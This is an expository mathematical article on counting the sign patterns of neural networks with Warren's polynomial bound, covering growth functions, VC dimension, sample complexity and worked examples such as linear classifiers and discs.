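# Counting the sign patterns of neural networks with Warren's polynomial bound

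## Sign patterns, labellings and what they say about learning

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training changes only the numbers. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics concerned with how many examples a program needs before its answers on new cases become reliable. It measures such a formula by counting the different lists of yes/no answers the formula can give on a fixed list of inputs as the adjustable numbers take every possible value. An exact count is out of reach for all but the simplest networks, but a theorem about polynomials that the mathematician Hugh Warren published in 1968 gives an upper bound for a large family of them.

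### A network as a function of its parameters

A neural network computes a function f(x, a), where x is the input and a is the list of the network's W parameters, its weights and biases. The list a is therefore a point in W-dimensional space. In an ordinary feed-forward network, each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The last unit outputs a single real number. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use the sign of that number to make a decision, which is yes if f(x, a) is greater than zero and no otherwise.

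When we use a trained network, we hold the parameters a fixed and vary the input x. The counting method instead fixes m inputs x₁, …, xₘ, called examples, and varies a over the whole parameter space. Each example then gives a function of the parameters alone, f(xᵢ, a), and the signs of these m functions at any one setting of a form a sign pattern. Each sign pattern corresponds to a labelling, which assigns yes or no to each of the m examples. Counting the labellings a network can produce on m examples therefore means counting the sign patterns of m functions in W variables, a problem in algebra and geometry that doesn't involve learning.

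There are infinitely many parameter settings but at most 2^m labellings of m examples, because a labelling is a string of m yeses and noes, so infinitely many settings must share a labelling. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) illustrate this in their lecture notes with a movable threshold on a line, which gives one label to everything on its right and the other to everything on its left. Moving the threshold between two neighbouring examples changes no labels, so m examples have only m + 1 possible labellings.

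### The smallest case, worked

Now let the formula be wx + b, with one input and two parameters, and let the inputs be m different points on a line. As x increases, wx + b rises, falls or stays constant, so it crosses zero at most once, and the answers change at most once from left to right. Two labellings have no change (all yes, all no). Each of the m − 1 gaps between neighbouring points allows two more, one that switches from no to yes there and one that switches from yes to no. The total is 2 + 2(m − 1) = 2m. On three points, the formula can produce 6 of the 8 possible labellings, all except yes-no-yes and no-yes-no.

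Counting in parameter space gives the same number, and this second derivation, unlike the first, generalises. In the plane with coordinates w and b, each example xᵢ defines the line xᵢw + b = 0, which separates the settings that label xᵢ yes from those that label it no. All m lines pass through the origin, so they cut the plane into 2m wedges, and the labels are constant within each wedge. Zero counts as no, so settings on a line repeat the labelling of the wedge on the no side. With more parameters and layers, the lines become curved surfaces and the wedges become irregular regions. Warren's bound limits how many sign patterns the polynomials defining these surfaces can have.

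### Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

A fixed architecture yields a class of yes/no functions as its parameters a vary. The growth function of this class at m is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on m examples, over all choices of those examples. The class shatters a set of m examples if it produces all 2^m labellings of them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began developing the theory in the Soviet Union in the 1960s (Sutherland, 2023, lecture notes *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*).

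The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) stresses the word "some" in the definition of VC dimension. To show that the VC dimension is at least m, it is enough to find one set of m examples that the class shatters, while to show that it is less than m, one must prove that the class shatters no set of m examples. Lower bounds therefore tend to be constructions, and upper bounds tend to be counting arguments.

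The function wx + b can label m distinct points on a line in 2m ways. This gives all 4 labellings of two points but only 6 of the 8 labellings of three, so the VC dimension is 2. With n inputs, w·x + b has n + 1 parameters and VC dimension n + 1. The VC dimension is at least n + 1 because the function can produce every labelling of the origin and the n points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. With labels coded as +1 and −1, each weight is set to the label of its point, and b is set to half the label of the origin. The output at the origin is b, which has the correct sign. The output at each other point is its weight plus b, which has the sign of the weight because b is only half as large.

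For the upper bound, take any n + 2 points in n-dimensional space. There are coefficients c₁, …, cₙ₊₂, not all zero, such that the cᵢ sum to zero and the cᵢxᵢ also sum to zero. Let f(x) = w·x + b. Then the values cᵢf(xᵢ) sum to zero for any w and b. Suppose f gave yes at the points with positive coefficients and no at those with negative ones. Every term of the sum would be zero or more, and at least one would be strictly positive, so the sum could not be zero. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on the line, the relation is f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = 0, which rules out the labelling yes-no-yes. Reversing the signs of the coefficients rules out no-yes-no.

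The VC dimension also limits how many labellings a class can produce on longer lists of examples. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer, Saharon Shelah and others found independently, states that if a class has VC dimension v, its growth function at m is at most the number of ways to choose v or fewer items out of m. When m is at least v, that number is at most (em/v)^v, with e ≈ 2.718. The growth function therefore equals 2^m up to m = v and is at most a polynomial in m of degree v after that, so the class cannot produce, say, half of all labellings for every m.

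An interval classifier labels points between two movable endpoints yes and all other points no. This class also has two parameters and VC dimension 2. Its labellings of m points are the runs of consecutive yeses plus the all-no labelling, for a total of m(m + 1)/2 + 1.

| Examples m | All labellings, 2^m | Sign of wx + b, 2m | Intervals | Sauer–Shelah ceiling for VC dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
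| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 56 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 211 | 211 |

Intervals reach the ceiling exactly and the linear formula falls well short of it, although the two classes have the same parameter count and VC dimension. The growth function can therefore distinguish classes with the same VC dimension, which is one reason to count labellings directly.

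### How the count limits the examples needed

For a single function chosen in advance, Zhao gives the standard estimate. The chance that its error rate on m independent examples differs from its true error rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). A training algorithm picks its parameters after looking at the data, so this estimate does not directly apply to the function it picks. If the algorithm chooses among N functions, we can add up the estimates to show that the chance of such a discrepancy for at least one of them is at most 2Ne^(−2mε²), but this sum is useless when there are infinitely many functions.

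To handle an infinite class, we imagine a second sample of m examples and compare the error on the real sample with the error on the imaginary one. This comparison involves only 2m inputs, and the class can label them in no more ways than its growth function at 2m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give this proof in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. When the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows polynomially in m, while the probability that a given labelling's errors on the two samples differ by more than a fixed amount shrinks exponentially.

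Sutherland gives a convenient version of the bound. On average over samples of size m, the largest amount by which any function's true error exceeds its training error is at most √((2/m) ln G(m)), where G is the growth function of the class. For wx + b on 1,000 examples, the growth function is 2,000 and the bound is about 0.12. On 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.045. For a class that shatters everything, the growth function is 2^m and the bound is 1.18 for every m. That bound is vacuous, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

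The full theorem fixes two tolerances. The error ε is how far from ideal the final function may be on new examples, and the confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the whole procedure may fail. For a class of VC dimension v, the number of examples that is both sufficient and, for the worst distribution, necessary is, up to constant factors:

- (v + log(1/δ))/ε, if some function in the class labels everything correctly;
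- (v + log(1/δ))/ε², if perhaps none does and the aim is to come within ε of the best one.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the settled rates. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name of this framework. Halving ε doubles the number of examples needed in the first case and quadruples it in the second. If v is infinite, no number of examples suffices for every distribution.

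Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, quotes the lower bound in the error-free case as the larger of (v − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. A class of VC dimension 3,201 thus needs at least 10,000 examples before any algorithm can guarantee 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. Such a bound holds because, if a class shatters 2m points and the algorithm sees only m of them, the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest, since every way of labelling the remaining points agrees with some function in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a precise version: for any algorithm given m examples, there is a distribution on which some function in the class is perfect but the algorithm has error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

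In the error-free case, the classic upper bound covers any algorithm that returns a function fitting all the training data, but it has v log(1/ε) where the optimal rate has v. Hanneke removed the logarithm by training many classifiers on overlapping portions of the data and letting them vote. Ben-David and colleagues note that, for some classes, the extra factor is unavoidable for algorithms that must return a single member of the class, as ordinary training of one network does.

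### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves out

The theorem requires the examples and the new cases to be drawn independently from the same distribution. The class must also be fixed before the data arrive, so the guarantee doesn't cover an architecture adjusted in light of the results unless the class includes all the alternatives. The upper bound holds for every distribution, but the matching lower bound shows only that some distribution requires that many examples. Learning from a particular distribution may take far fewer examples than v suggests, which is part of why the theorem is of little use when parameters greatly outnumber examples.

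The proof also requires the sets of samples it uses to be regular enough to have probabilities, a technical condition that most presentations pass over. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One...* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) shows that this condition cannot simply be dropped. It constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and a rule that always fits its training data but can still be wrong on essentially every new case, however many examples it gets. Unlike earlier versions, this example needs no extra axioms of set theory. The construction accumulates sets of measure zero by transfinite recursion, which is nothing like what a network computes, so the condition matters more for stating the theorem carefully than for practice.

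The theorem also ignores computation, which is a larger omission. It assumes that the algorithm can find a good setting of the parameters, however long the search takes. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) explicitly sets this issue aside. A small VC dimension means that the data would suffice to single out a good function, but finding that function may still be computationally infeasible.

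For networks that output a real number instead of a decision, the corresponding measure is the pseudodimension. It is the largest m for which one can choose m examples, and a threshold for each, so that every pattern of outputs "above" and "not above" their thresholds occurs for some setting of the parameters. Bartlett and colleagues point out that it equals the VC dimension for the networks considered here, which have a fixed architecture and fixed activation functions, so any bound on one also applies to the other.

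### Why W does not settle the count

The VC dimension equals the number of parameters in the linear example, but in general it can be smaller or larger. The formula (w₁ + … + wₖ)x + b has k + 1 parameters but produces only 2m labellings of m points on a line, because only the sum of the weights matters. Course notes from the University of Washington describe a class with a single real parameter α, whose answer on the whole number x is the x-th binary digit of α. Every finite string of yeses and noes begins some number's binary expansion, so this class shatters arbitrarily long lists of examples and has infinite VC dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David get the same result from a less contrived class, the sign of sin(θx) with one parameter θ. For a fixed nonzero x, the sine changes sign infinitely often as θ grows, whereas a polynomial in θ can change sign at most as many times as its degree.

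Real networks lie between these extremes, and the number of labellings they can produce depends on more than the number of parameters, W. Yang and colleagues compare feed-forward networks with the same W. If the units are simple on/off thresholds, the largest possible VC dimension grows like W log W, whatever the depth. With ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), it also grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. With sigmoid units, which are smooth S-shaped curves, the known bounds are much worse. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, the length of the input matters too, at least in the simplified version they analyse.

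## Warren's bound on the sign patterns of polynomials

Warren's theorem applies when the m functions whose signs give a network's answers are polynomials in its W parameters. The proof extends the wedge-counting argument for wx + b, and half of the proof appears in the linear case with any number of parameters.

### Linear classifiers, counted exactly

The function w·x + b with n inputs has W = n + 1 parameters. Each example gives a plane through the origin of parameter space, where "plane" means a flat set of dimension W − 1. These planes replace the lines in the wedge count. Suppose they are in general position, meaning that any k of them, for k up to W, meet in a flat set of dimension exactly W − k. Let C(m, W) be the number of cells into which m such planes cut the space.

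The m old planes cut a new plane P along m flat sets one dimension lower, again in general position, so they divide P into C(m, W − 1) regions. Each region lies inside exactly one old cell and splits it in two, so C(m + 1, W) = C(m, W) + C(m, W − 1). The base cases are C(1, W) = 2, because one plane makes two cells, and C(m, 1) = 2, because when W = 1 the only "plane" is the origin, which divides the line into two half-lines. The solution is C(m, W) = 2·S(m − 1, W − 1), where S(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k or fewer items out of m.

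For W = 2 this gives 2m, as in the wedge count. For a classifier with two inputs (W = 3) and four points in the plane, it gives 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, the two missing labellings are those that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, give this induction and then deal with points in special position. Every achievable labelling stays achievable if the points move by a small enough amount, and some such movement brings them into general position. Points in special position therefore never have more achievable labellings than the same number in general position. Learning theorists usually credit the formula to the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, but Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and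 three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any dimension.

The share C(m, W)/2^m equals the chance of getting at most W − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is therefore exactly one half when m = 2W, and for large W it falls steeply as m passes 2W. With W = 100, the approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a share of about 99.998 per cent for 150 points and below 0.1 per cent for 250.

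### The theorem

The degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, and here we count only the exponents of the parameters. The two-layer formula w₂(w₁x + b₁) + b₂ has degree 2, because of the term w₂w₁x. The polynomial can depend on the input in any way, since each xᵢ is a fixed number.

Let p₁, …, pₘ be real polynomials in W real variables, each of degree at most d, with d ≥ 1 and m ≥ W. Warren (1968) proved in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds* that removing every point where some pᵢ is zero splits W-dimensional space into at most (4edm/W)^W connected components, or cells. Each polynomial keeps its sign throughout a cell, so the same bound holds for the number of sign patterns made up only of pluses and minuses.

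Warren's bound can fail without the condition m ≥ W. For example, the single polynomial w₁ in 100 variables has two cells, but the formula gives (4e/100)^100, which is far below 1. When m < W, the bound to use for sign patterns is the trivial 2^m. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) does this, and also covers lists with repeated polynomials by keeping one copy of each and applying the trivial bound to those if fewer than W remain. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) quotes the cell bound without the condition, which causes no problem there because the paper has only two variables.

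### How many pieces a zero set can have

A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. The analogue in more variables bounds the number of connected pieces of a zero set. Ivan Petrovskii and Olga Oleinik, René Thom, and John Milnor each proved bounds of this kind between 1949 and 1965. In *Tools from Higher Algebra*, Alon quotes Milnor's version, which states that the set where several polynomials of degree at most d in W variables all vanish has at most d(2d − 1)^(W−1) connected pieces, however many polynomials there are.

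The number comes from counting highest and lowest points. Let F be the sum of the squares of the polynomials. It has degree at most 2d and is zero exactly where all of them are zero. For small positive δ and ε, the region where F + δ|a|² ≤ ε is a slightly thickened version of this zero set. The δ term keeps the region bounded, and for suitable δ and ε, different pieces of the zero set lie in different pieces of the region.

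If we fix a direction as "up", every piece of the region has a highest and a lowest point, both on its boundary. At such a point, the polynomial F + δ|a|² − ε and its W − 1 partial derivatives in the horizontal directions are all zero. These are W equations in W unknowns, one of degree 2d and the others of degree 2d − 1. By Bézout's theorem, the system has at most 2d(2d − 1)^(W−1) isolated solutions, and a suitable choice of ε and of the direction ensures that all the relevant solutions are isolated. Each piece gives two of these solutions, so there are at most d(2d − 1)^(W−1) pieces.

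The exponent in the bound must grow with W. For a tiny ε > 0, the plane curve (x−1)²(x−2)²(x−3)² + (y−1)²(y−2)²(y−3)² = ε consists of nine small ovals, one around each point of a 3-by-3 grid, and the polynomial has degree 6. The same construction in W variables, with D factors per variable, has degree 2D and gives D^W pieces.

Milnor's bound yields a crude version of Warren's theorem. The product Q of all m polynomials has degree at most dm. With an extra variable t, the surface Q(a)·t = 1 has exactly one piece above each cell, so there are at most (dm + 1)(2dm + 1)^W cells. This bound is polynomial in m, but it lacks Warren's division by W, which comes from treating the zero sets of the m polynomials separately. With m = 10W and d fixed, Warren's bound grows like C^W for a constant C, while the crude one grows like (cW)^W for a constant c.

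### Shifting the surfaces into general position

Two things can go wrong if we count cells of the original surfaces. The surfaces may touch, or too many of them may pass through one point. Some labellings may also occur only on a surface, and so in no cell. For example, suppose the two polynomials are a and −a, with one parameter a, and zero counts as no. Positive a gives yes-no, negative a gives no-yes, and a = 0 gives no-no, so there are three labellings but only two cells.

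A small shift cures both problems. Choose one parameter setting for each labelling that occurs. There are finitely many, so among the positive values that the polynomials take at these settings there is a smallest one, e. From each polynomial subtract its own positive constant, smaller than e. Values that were positive stay positive, and values that were zero or negative are now negative. Each chosen setting therefore keeps its labelling and no longer lies on any surface. Two settings with different labellings lie in different cells, because some polynomial changes sign along every path between them. In the example, the polynomials become a − λ and −a − μ, and no-no now has a cell of its own between −μ and λ. (Anthony and Bartlett count zero as yes, so they add the constants instead.)

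The constants can take any values in a small interval, so we can choose them to put the shifted surfaces in general position. Sard's theorem, a standard result of analysis, implies that for almost every choice of constants, the gradients of the surfaces are linearly independent wherever several of them meet, so the surfaces never touch without crossing and no point lies on more than W of them. The number of labellings is then at most the number of cells of an arrangement in general position.

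### Adding the surfaces one at a time

The induction for planes now works for curved surfaces, with inequalities in place of equalities. When a new surface is added to an arrangement, the old surfaces cut it into connected pieces, and each piece divides the cell it lies in into at most two. The number of cells therefore grows by at most the number of pieces.

To bound the pieces, apply the same reasoning inside the new surface, where the old surfaces appear as cuts one dimension lower. Continue until no cuts are left. The result is a sum over all subsets of the m surfaces:

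number of cells ≤ the sum, over every subset, of the number of connected pieces in the intersection of its members.

The empty subset stands for the whole space and contributes 1. For three lines in the plane that form a triangle, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, the exact number of cells. For two circles that cross at two points, the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but there are only four cells. The bound is too large here because cutting a closed loop at two points leaves two arcs, while the inequality allows for three.

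In general position, subsets of more than W surfaces have no common point and contribute nothing. Anthony and Bartlett bound each remaining term by 2(2d)^W, a slightly looser figure than Milnor's, and there are S(m, W) such terms. Since S(m, W) is at most (em/W)^W when m ≥ W, the number of labellings is at most

2(2d)^W · S(m, W) ≤ 2(2edm/W)^W.

From here on, "Warren's bound" means the right-hand side of this inequality.

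Anthony and Bartlett's historical notes credit the subset sum essentially to Warren, who was studying how well polynomials can approximate other functions. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum brought the method into learning theory at a 1993 conference, where Shai Ben-David and Michael Lindenbaum presented a similar idea. Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre then noticed that the subset sum applies to any smooth functions for which one can bound the number of pieces, which made it possible to use Askold Khovanskii's results on exponentials.

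### Cells, zeros and the constant in front

Three versions of the formula circulate, with 2e, 4e and 8e inside the bracket, and they count different things.

The 2e version counts yes/no labellings, in which zero goes with one of the two sides. For counting cells, shifting each polynomial in one direction isn't enough. For example, removing the zero of a² from a line leaves two cells, but a² + λ with λ > 0 has no zeros and leaves one. Replacing each surface p = 0 with the pair p = ε and p = −ε, for small ε, fixes this, because a path between two original cells must cross some p = 0 and therefore also p = ε or p = −ε. Each choice of i polynomials now has 2^i variants, so the subset sum becomes 2(2d)^W times the sum of 2^i·(m choose i) for i from 0 to W. Alon quotes Warren's theorem in this detailed form, and for W of at least 2 the bound is no larger than (4edm/W)^W.

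The same pair of surfaces also handles patterns that record plus, minus and zero separately. Alon and Scheinerman, in *Degrees of Freedom Versus Dimension for Containment Orders*, choose one point for each three-valued pattern and set ε to half the smallest nonzero absolute value of any polynomial at these points. They then replace each p by p + ε and p − ε. At a chosen point, both are positive if p is positive; both are negative if p is negative; and the first is positive and the second negative if p is zero. Distinct three-valued patterns of m polynomials therefore give distinct plus/minus patterns of 2m polynomials, so Warren's theorem bounds the number of three-valued patterns by (8edm/W)^W.

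Ten lines in general position divide the plane into 56 cells, 100 line segments and rays, and 45 crossing points, and each of these 201 pieces has its own three-valued sign pattern. Doubling each line into two close parallel lines divides the plane into exactly 201 cells, one for each pattern.

| Form | What it counts | Value for W = 2, d = 1, m = 10 | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(2edm/W)^W, Anthony and Bartlett | yes/no labellings | 1,478 | 56 |
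| (4edm/W)^W, Warren | cells | 2,956 | 56 |
| (8edm/W)^W, Alon | patterns of plus, minus and zero | 11,822 | 201 |

Much of the excess in this small case arises because the bound allows 2(2d)^W = 8 pieces per intersection, while each line and each crossing point has only one.

The constant 8e can also be reduced. Since p + e and p − e are never zero at the same point, a subset that contains both contributes nothing to the sum. Leaving out those subsets lowers the bound on three-valued patterns to 2(4edm/W)^W.

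Papers often attribute one of these forms to Warren without mentioning which signs it covers. Basu and Parida (2024), in *Bounds on the Realizations of Zero-Nonzero Patterns and Sign Conditions of Polynomials*, credit him with a three-valued count, written as O(dm)^W. Alon and Scheinerman more carefully call that result "essentially" his. *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (2025) gives the 4e expression as a bound on the number of pieces of the region where all the polynomials are positive. That is true but much weaker than the theorem, which bounds the total number of pieces across all regions where each polynomial has a fixed nonzero sign.

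Mixing up the forms changes only constants. Doubling the number inside the bracket multiplies the bound by 2^W, which adds W to its base-2 logarithm. For W = 10, d = 2 and m = 100, the logarithms of the three forms are about 69, 78 and 88. The logarithms of the trivial bounds are 100 for two-valued signs and about 158 for three-valued ones, so comparing a count with 2^m makes sense only if the count treats zero as one of the two signs.

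The constants in Warren's bound matter when the leading term is settled. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) uses Warren's theorem to count certain combinatorial objects and compares the result with a direct polyhedral count. The logarithms of the two bounds have the same leading term, but the next term has a larger coefficient in Warren's.

### How close the bound comes to the truth

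Let each of the m polynomials be a product of d linear functions, with all dm planes in general position. The planes divide the space into S(dm, W) cells, and S(dm, W) is at least (dm/W)^W. Warren's cell bound is larger than this count by a factor of at most (4e)^W, or about 10.9 per parameter.

Basu, Pollack and Roy (2006), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Semi-Algebraically Connected Components*, closed the corresponding gap for the count that includes pieces on which some polynomials are zero. They proved that, for fixed d and W and growing m, the number of pieces is at most (2dm)^W/W! plus lower-order terms, and products of linear functions attain that leading term. The previous best bound had 8 in place of 2, which they attribute to a perturbation step that replaced the given polynomials with about four times as many. However, their lower-order terms contain a factor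 of d to a power of order W². For a network with thousands of parameters, these terms far exceed the leading one at any realistic m, so their result doesn't replace Warren's bound in practice.

These products show that the bound is nearly sharp for cells, but not that it is nearly sharp for sign patterns, since different cells can have the same pattern. With one parameter, a polynomial with d roots makes d + 1 cells but only two sign patterns, plus and minus. Two quadratics with four roots between them make five cells. These cells have four different patterns if the roots of the two quadratics alternate, but only three if both roots of one come before both roots of the other. For linear polynomials, each sign pattern describes a convex region, which is a single cell, so the two counts are equal.

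The number of sign patterns can nevertheless come close to the bound. If the roots of quadratics 1, 2, …, k in one parameter appear along the line in the order 1, 2, …, k, 1, 2, …, k, then from left to right the signs flip one by one from plus to minus and then back, which produces 2k different patterns. If m quadratics are divided equally among W parameters, with each quadratic depending on a single parameter, the patterns for different parameters combine independently, for a total of (2m/W)^W. This is (dm/W)^W with d = 2, within a factor of 2(2e)^W of Warren's bound. When d is large compared with m, however, the number of cells can exceed 2^m many times over, and the trivial bound of 2^m patterns is tighter.

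A natural example comes from geometry. The order type of n labelled points in the plane records, for every three of them, whether they run clockwise, run anticlockwise or lie on a line. Each orientation is the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the 2n coordinates, and there are about n³/6 such polynomials. Jacob Goodman and Richard Pollack used Milnor's theorem to show that there are at most n^(6n) order types for points with no three on a line. Alon used the form of the bound that divides by W and obtained n^(4n), up to a vanishing relative correction in the exponent, which is the true order of magnitude. The crude argument therefore gives the wrong exponent here, while the choice between the constants 2e, 4e and 8e does not affect it.

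### Patterns that record only zero or nonzero

A zero pattern records which polynomials are zero at a point and ignores the signs of the others. *On the number of zero-patterns of a sequence of polynomials* (Rónyai, Babai and Ganapathy, 2001) bounds the number of zero patterns with a much shorter proof than the one for sign patterns, and the proof works over any field, including the complex numbers and finite fields. The bound is (dm choose W) when d is at least 2 and S(m, W) for linear polynomials. When m is at least dW, these bounds are within a factor of 7.25^W of the best possible.

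A slightly weaker bound has a short proof. Choose one point vᵢ for each zero pattern, and let gᵢ be the product of all the polynomials that are nonzero at vᵢ. Then gᵢ(vⱼ) is nonzero only if every factor of gᵢ is also a factor of gⱼ.

The products gᵢ are linearly independent. Suppose some nontrivial linear combination of them were identically zero. Among the products with nonzero coefficients, let gⱼ be one with the fewest factors. Every other product in the combination has at least as many factors as gⱼ and a different set of them, so it includes a factor that is not in gⱼ, and that factor is zero at vⱼ. Since gⱼ is nonzero at vⱼ, the combination is nonzero there too, which is a contradiction. The products are polynomials of degree at most dm, which form a space of dimension (dm + W choose W), so there are at most that many zero patterns.

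This elementary proof can't replace Warren's theorem for networks with yes/no answers, because it counts zero patterns and those answers depend on signs. The 56 cells made by ten lines have 56 different sign patterns but the same zero pattern, since none of the lines' polynomials is zero inside a cell. Basu and colleagues also note that the method doesn't help with signs.

### When the parameters lie on a smaller set

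The parameters of a model may have to satisfy polynomial equations. The allowed parameter values then form a variety, the common zero set of some polynomials, whose dimension p may be far smaller than the number W of coordinates. Warren's bound has W in the exponent, and we would like a bound with p there instead.

If two parameters are confined to a circle, a polynomial of degree d that isn't identically zero on the circle has at most 2d zeros there, so m such polynomials cut the circle into at most 2dm arcs. The number of sign patterns therefore grows at most linearly in dm, whereas over the whole plane it can grow like (dm)².

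Basu and Parida prove a general result of this type. Let V have dimension p and degree D, where the degree is the number of points in which a typical flat set of complementary dimension meets V, counted over the complex numbers. The number of three-valued sign patterns on V is at most C^p · D^p((dm)^p + D) for a constant C, and this bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. For zero patterns, their bound is simpler, D times the sum of (m choose i)·d^i for i from 0 to p.

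The usual proof shifts polynomials slightly, but shifting the equations that define V could change the degree of V. So Basu and Parida shift only the m given polynomials, reduce the problem to counting the pieces of certain subsets of V, and project these onto a space of dimension p, where the classical bound of Petrovskii and Oleinik applies.

For sign patterns, Basu and Parida assume that V is a union of varieties, each with full local dimension at every real point. The plane curve y² = x²(x − 1) violates this condition because the origin is an isolated real point, while the rest of the curve is one-dimensional. Smooth varieties satisfy it, and so do many singular ones, such as the variety of matrices of bounded rank. For p = 1, examples show that the bound has the right order in D and dm. For larger p, they leave open how far it can be improved.

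The gain depends on D, because p·log D enters the logarithm of the bound and D can be very large. If V has a polynomial parametrisation, it is often simpler to substitute it into the polynomials and apply Warren's theorem to the result. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix of rank at most 8 has a million entries and lies on a variety of dimension 15,936. It is also the product of a 1,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-1,000 matrix. Using the 16,000 entries of these two factors as the parameters at most doubles the degree of the polynomials and removes D from the bound.

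Basu and Parida's result is more useful where no such description is available. Their example is the set of all j-dimensional subspaces of an M-dimensional space, written in the set's standard coordinates. For M = 20 and j = 10, this set has dimension 100 and lies in a space of dimension 184,755. The coordinates are defined only up to a common factor, so their signs have no meaning, and the theorem for this case bounds the number of zero patterns instead.

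## Turning the count into a VC dimension

A class cannot shatter m examples if an upper bound on its number of labellings is below 2^m. For a fixed number of parameters W, Warren's bound grows only like m^W, so 2^m eventually exceeds it. The largest m for which the bound is still at least 2^m is therefore an upper bound on the VC dimension.

1. Fix any m examples and write the answer on each as a condition on the signs of polynomials in the parameters. The coordinates of the examples are now constants.
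2. Count the polynomials and find the highest degree d, in the parameters, of any of them. If each example needs s polynomials, there are ms in total.
3. Apply Warren's bound to all of them. If ms is at least W, the number of labellings is at most 2(2edms/W)^W.
4. Find the largest m for which 2^m does not exceed this number.

### Discs in the plane

A disc with centre (a, b) and radius r labels a point yes if the point lies inside it, so the class of discs has W = 3 parameters. The label of (x, y) is yes when r² − (x − a)² − (y − b)² is positive. This polynomial has degree 2 in a, b and r, so m points give m polynomials of degree 2, and Warren's bound is 2(4em/3)³. At m = 19 the bound is about 653,000, which is more than 2^19 = 524,288. At m = 20 it is about 762,000, which is less than 2^20 = 1,048,576, so discs cannot produce every labelling of 20 points. The VC dimension of discs is therefore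 at most 19.

The true value is 3. Discs shatter the corners of an equilateral triangle: a small disc around any corner contains only that corner, a disc centred on the midpoint of a side and slightly wider than that side contains two, a large disc contains all three, and a distant disc contains none. Discs cannot shatter four points. If they could, then for every split of the points into two groups, one disc would contain exactly the first group and another exactly the second. Subtracting the second disc's polynomial from the first's cancels the terms x² and y² and leaves a linear function of x and y that is positive on the first group and negative on the second, so a line would separate the groups. But the argument about n + 2 points in n dimensions showed that any four points in the plane can be split in a way that no line achieves.

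### Solving for m

A short computer search solves the inequality for particular numbers. A general formula takes more work because m appears on both sides. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues supply one in a lemma: if 2^m ≤ 2^t(mr/w)^w, with r ≥ 16 and m ≥ w ≥ t ≥ 0, then

m ≤ t + w log₂(2r log₂ r).

In the simplest use, w is the number of parameters, r is 2eds, and t is 1 because Warren's bound has a factor of 2 in front. The lemma allows a larger t because some arguments apply Warren's bound several times and gain a factor of 2 each time.

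The proof takes logarithms and uses the function g(x) = x − t − w log₂(xr/w), so the hypothesis becomes g(m) ≤ 0. This function is increasing once x exceeds w/ln 2. If g is at least zero at the claimed limit, then every larger x violates the hypothesis, so it is enough to check g there. That check reduces to r/(2 log₂ r) ≥ 2^(t/w). (The published proof mistakenly has r² instead of r.) The right-hand side is at most 2 because t ≤ w, and the left-hand side reaches 2 at r = 16, which explains the condition r ≥ 16.

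For discs r is 4e, about 10.9, which is below the 16 the lemma requires. Raising r to 16 only weakens the hypothesis, and the lemma then gives m ≤ 22. The formula also holds with r = 4e, because the inequality needed in the proof becomes 1.58 ≥ 1.26 when t/w = 1/3. This gives m ≤ 19.7, which rounds down to 19, the same answer the direct search found.

### Answers built from several conditions

In most classes, the answer on an example depends on more than one polynomial. *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) gives the standard bound for these classes. Suppose a Boolean formula, which combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not", gives the answer on each example. If the formula contains s distinct conditions, each stating that a polynomial of degree at most d in the W parameters is positive, negative or zero,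 then the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(8eds).

The proof follows the four steps. Let v be the VC dimension and take v examples that the class shatters. Substituting them into the formula gives at most vs polynomials in W variables. The signs of these polynomials, with zero recorded separately because the formula may contain equations, settle all v answers. The three-valued form of Warren's bound therefore gives 2^v ≤ (8edsv/W)^W, or after taking logarithms

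v ≤ W log₂(8eds) + W log₂(v/W).

If v/W is at most 8eds, the second term is no larger than the first and the theorem follows. If v/W were larger than 8eds, the first term would be smaller than the second, so y = v/W would satisfy y < 2 log₂ y. That inequality holds only for y between 2 and 4, but y would be larger than 8eds, which is at least 21.7, so this case never occurs.

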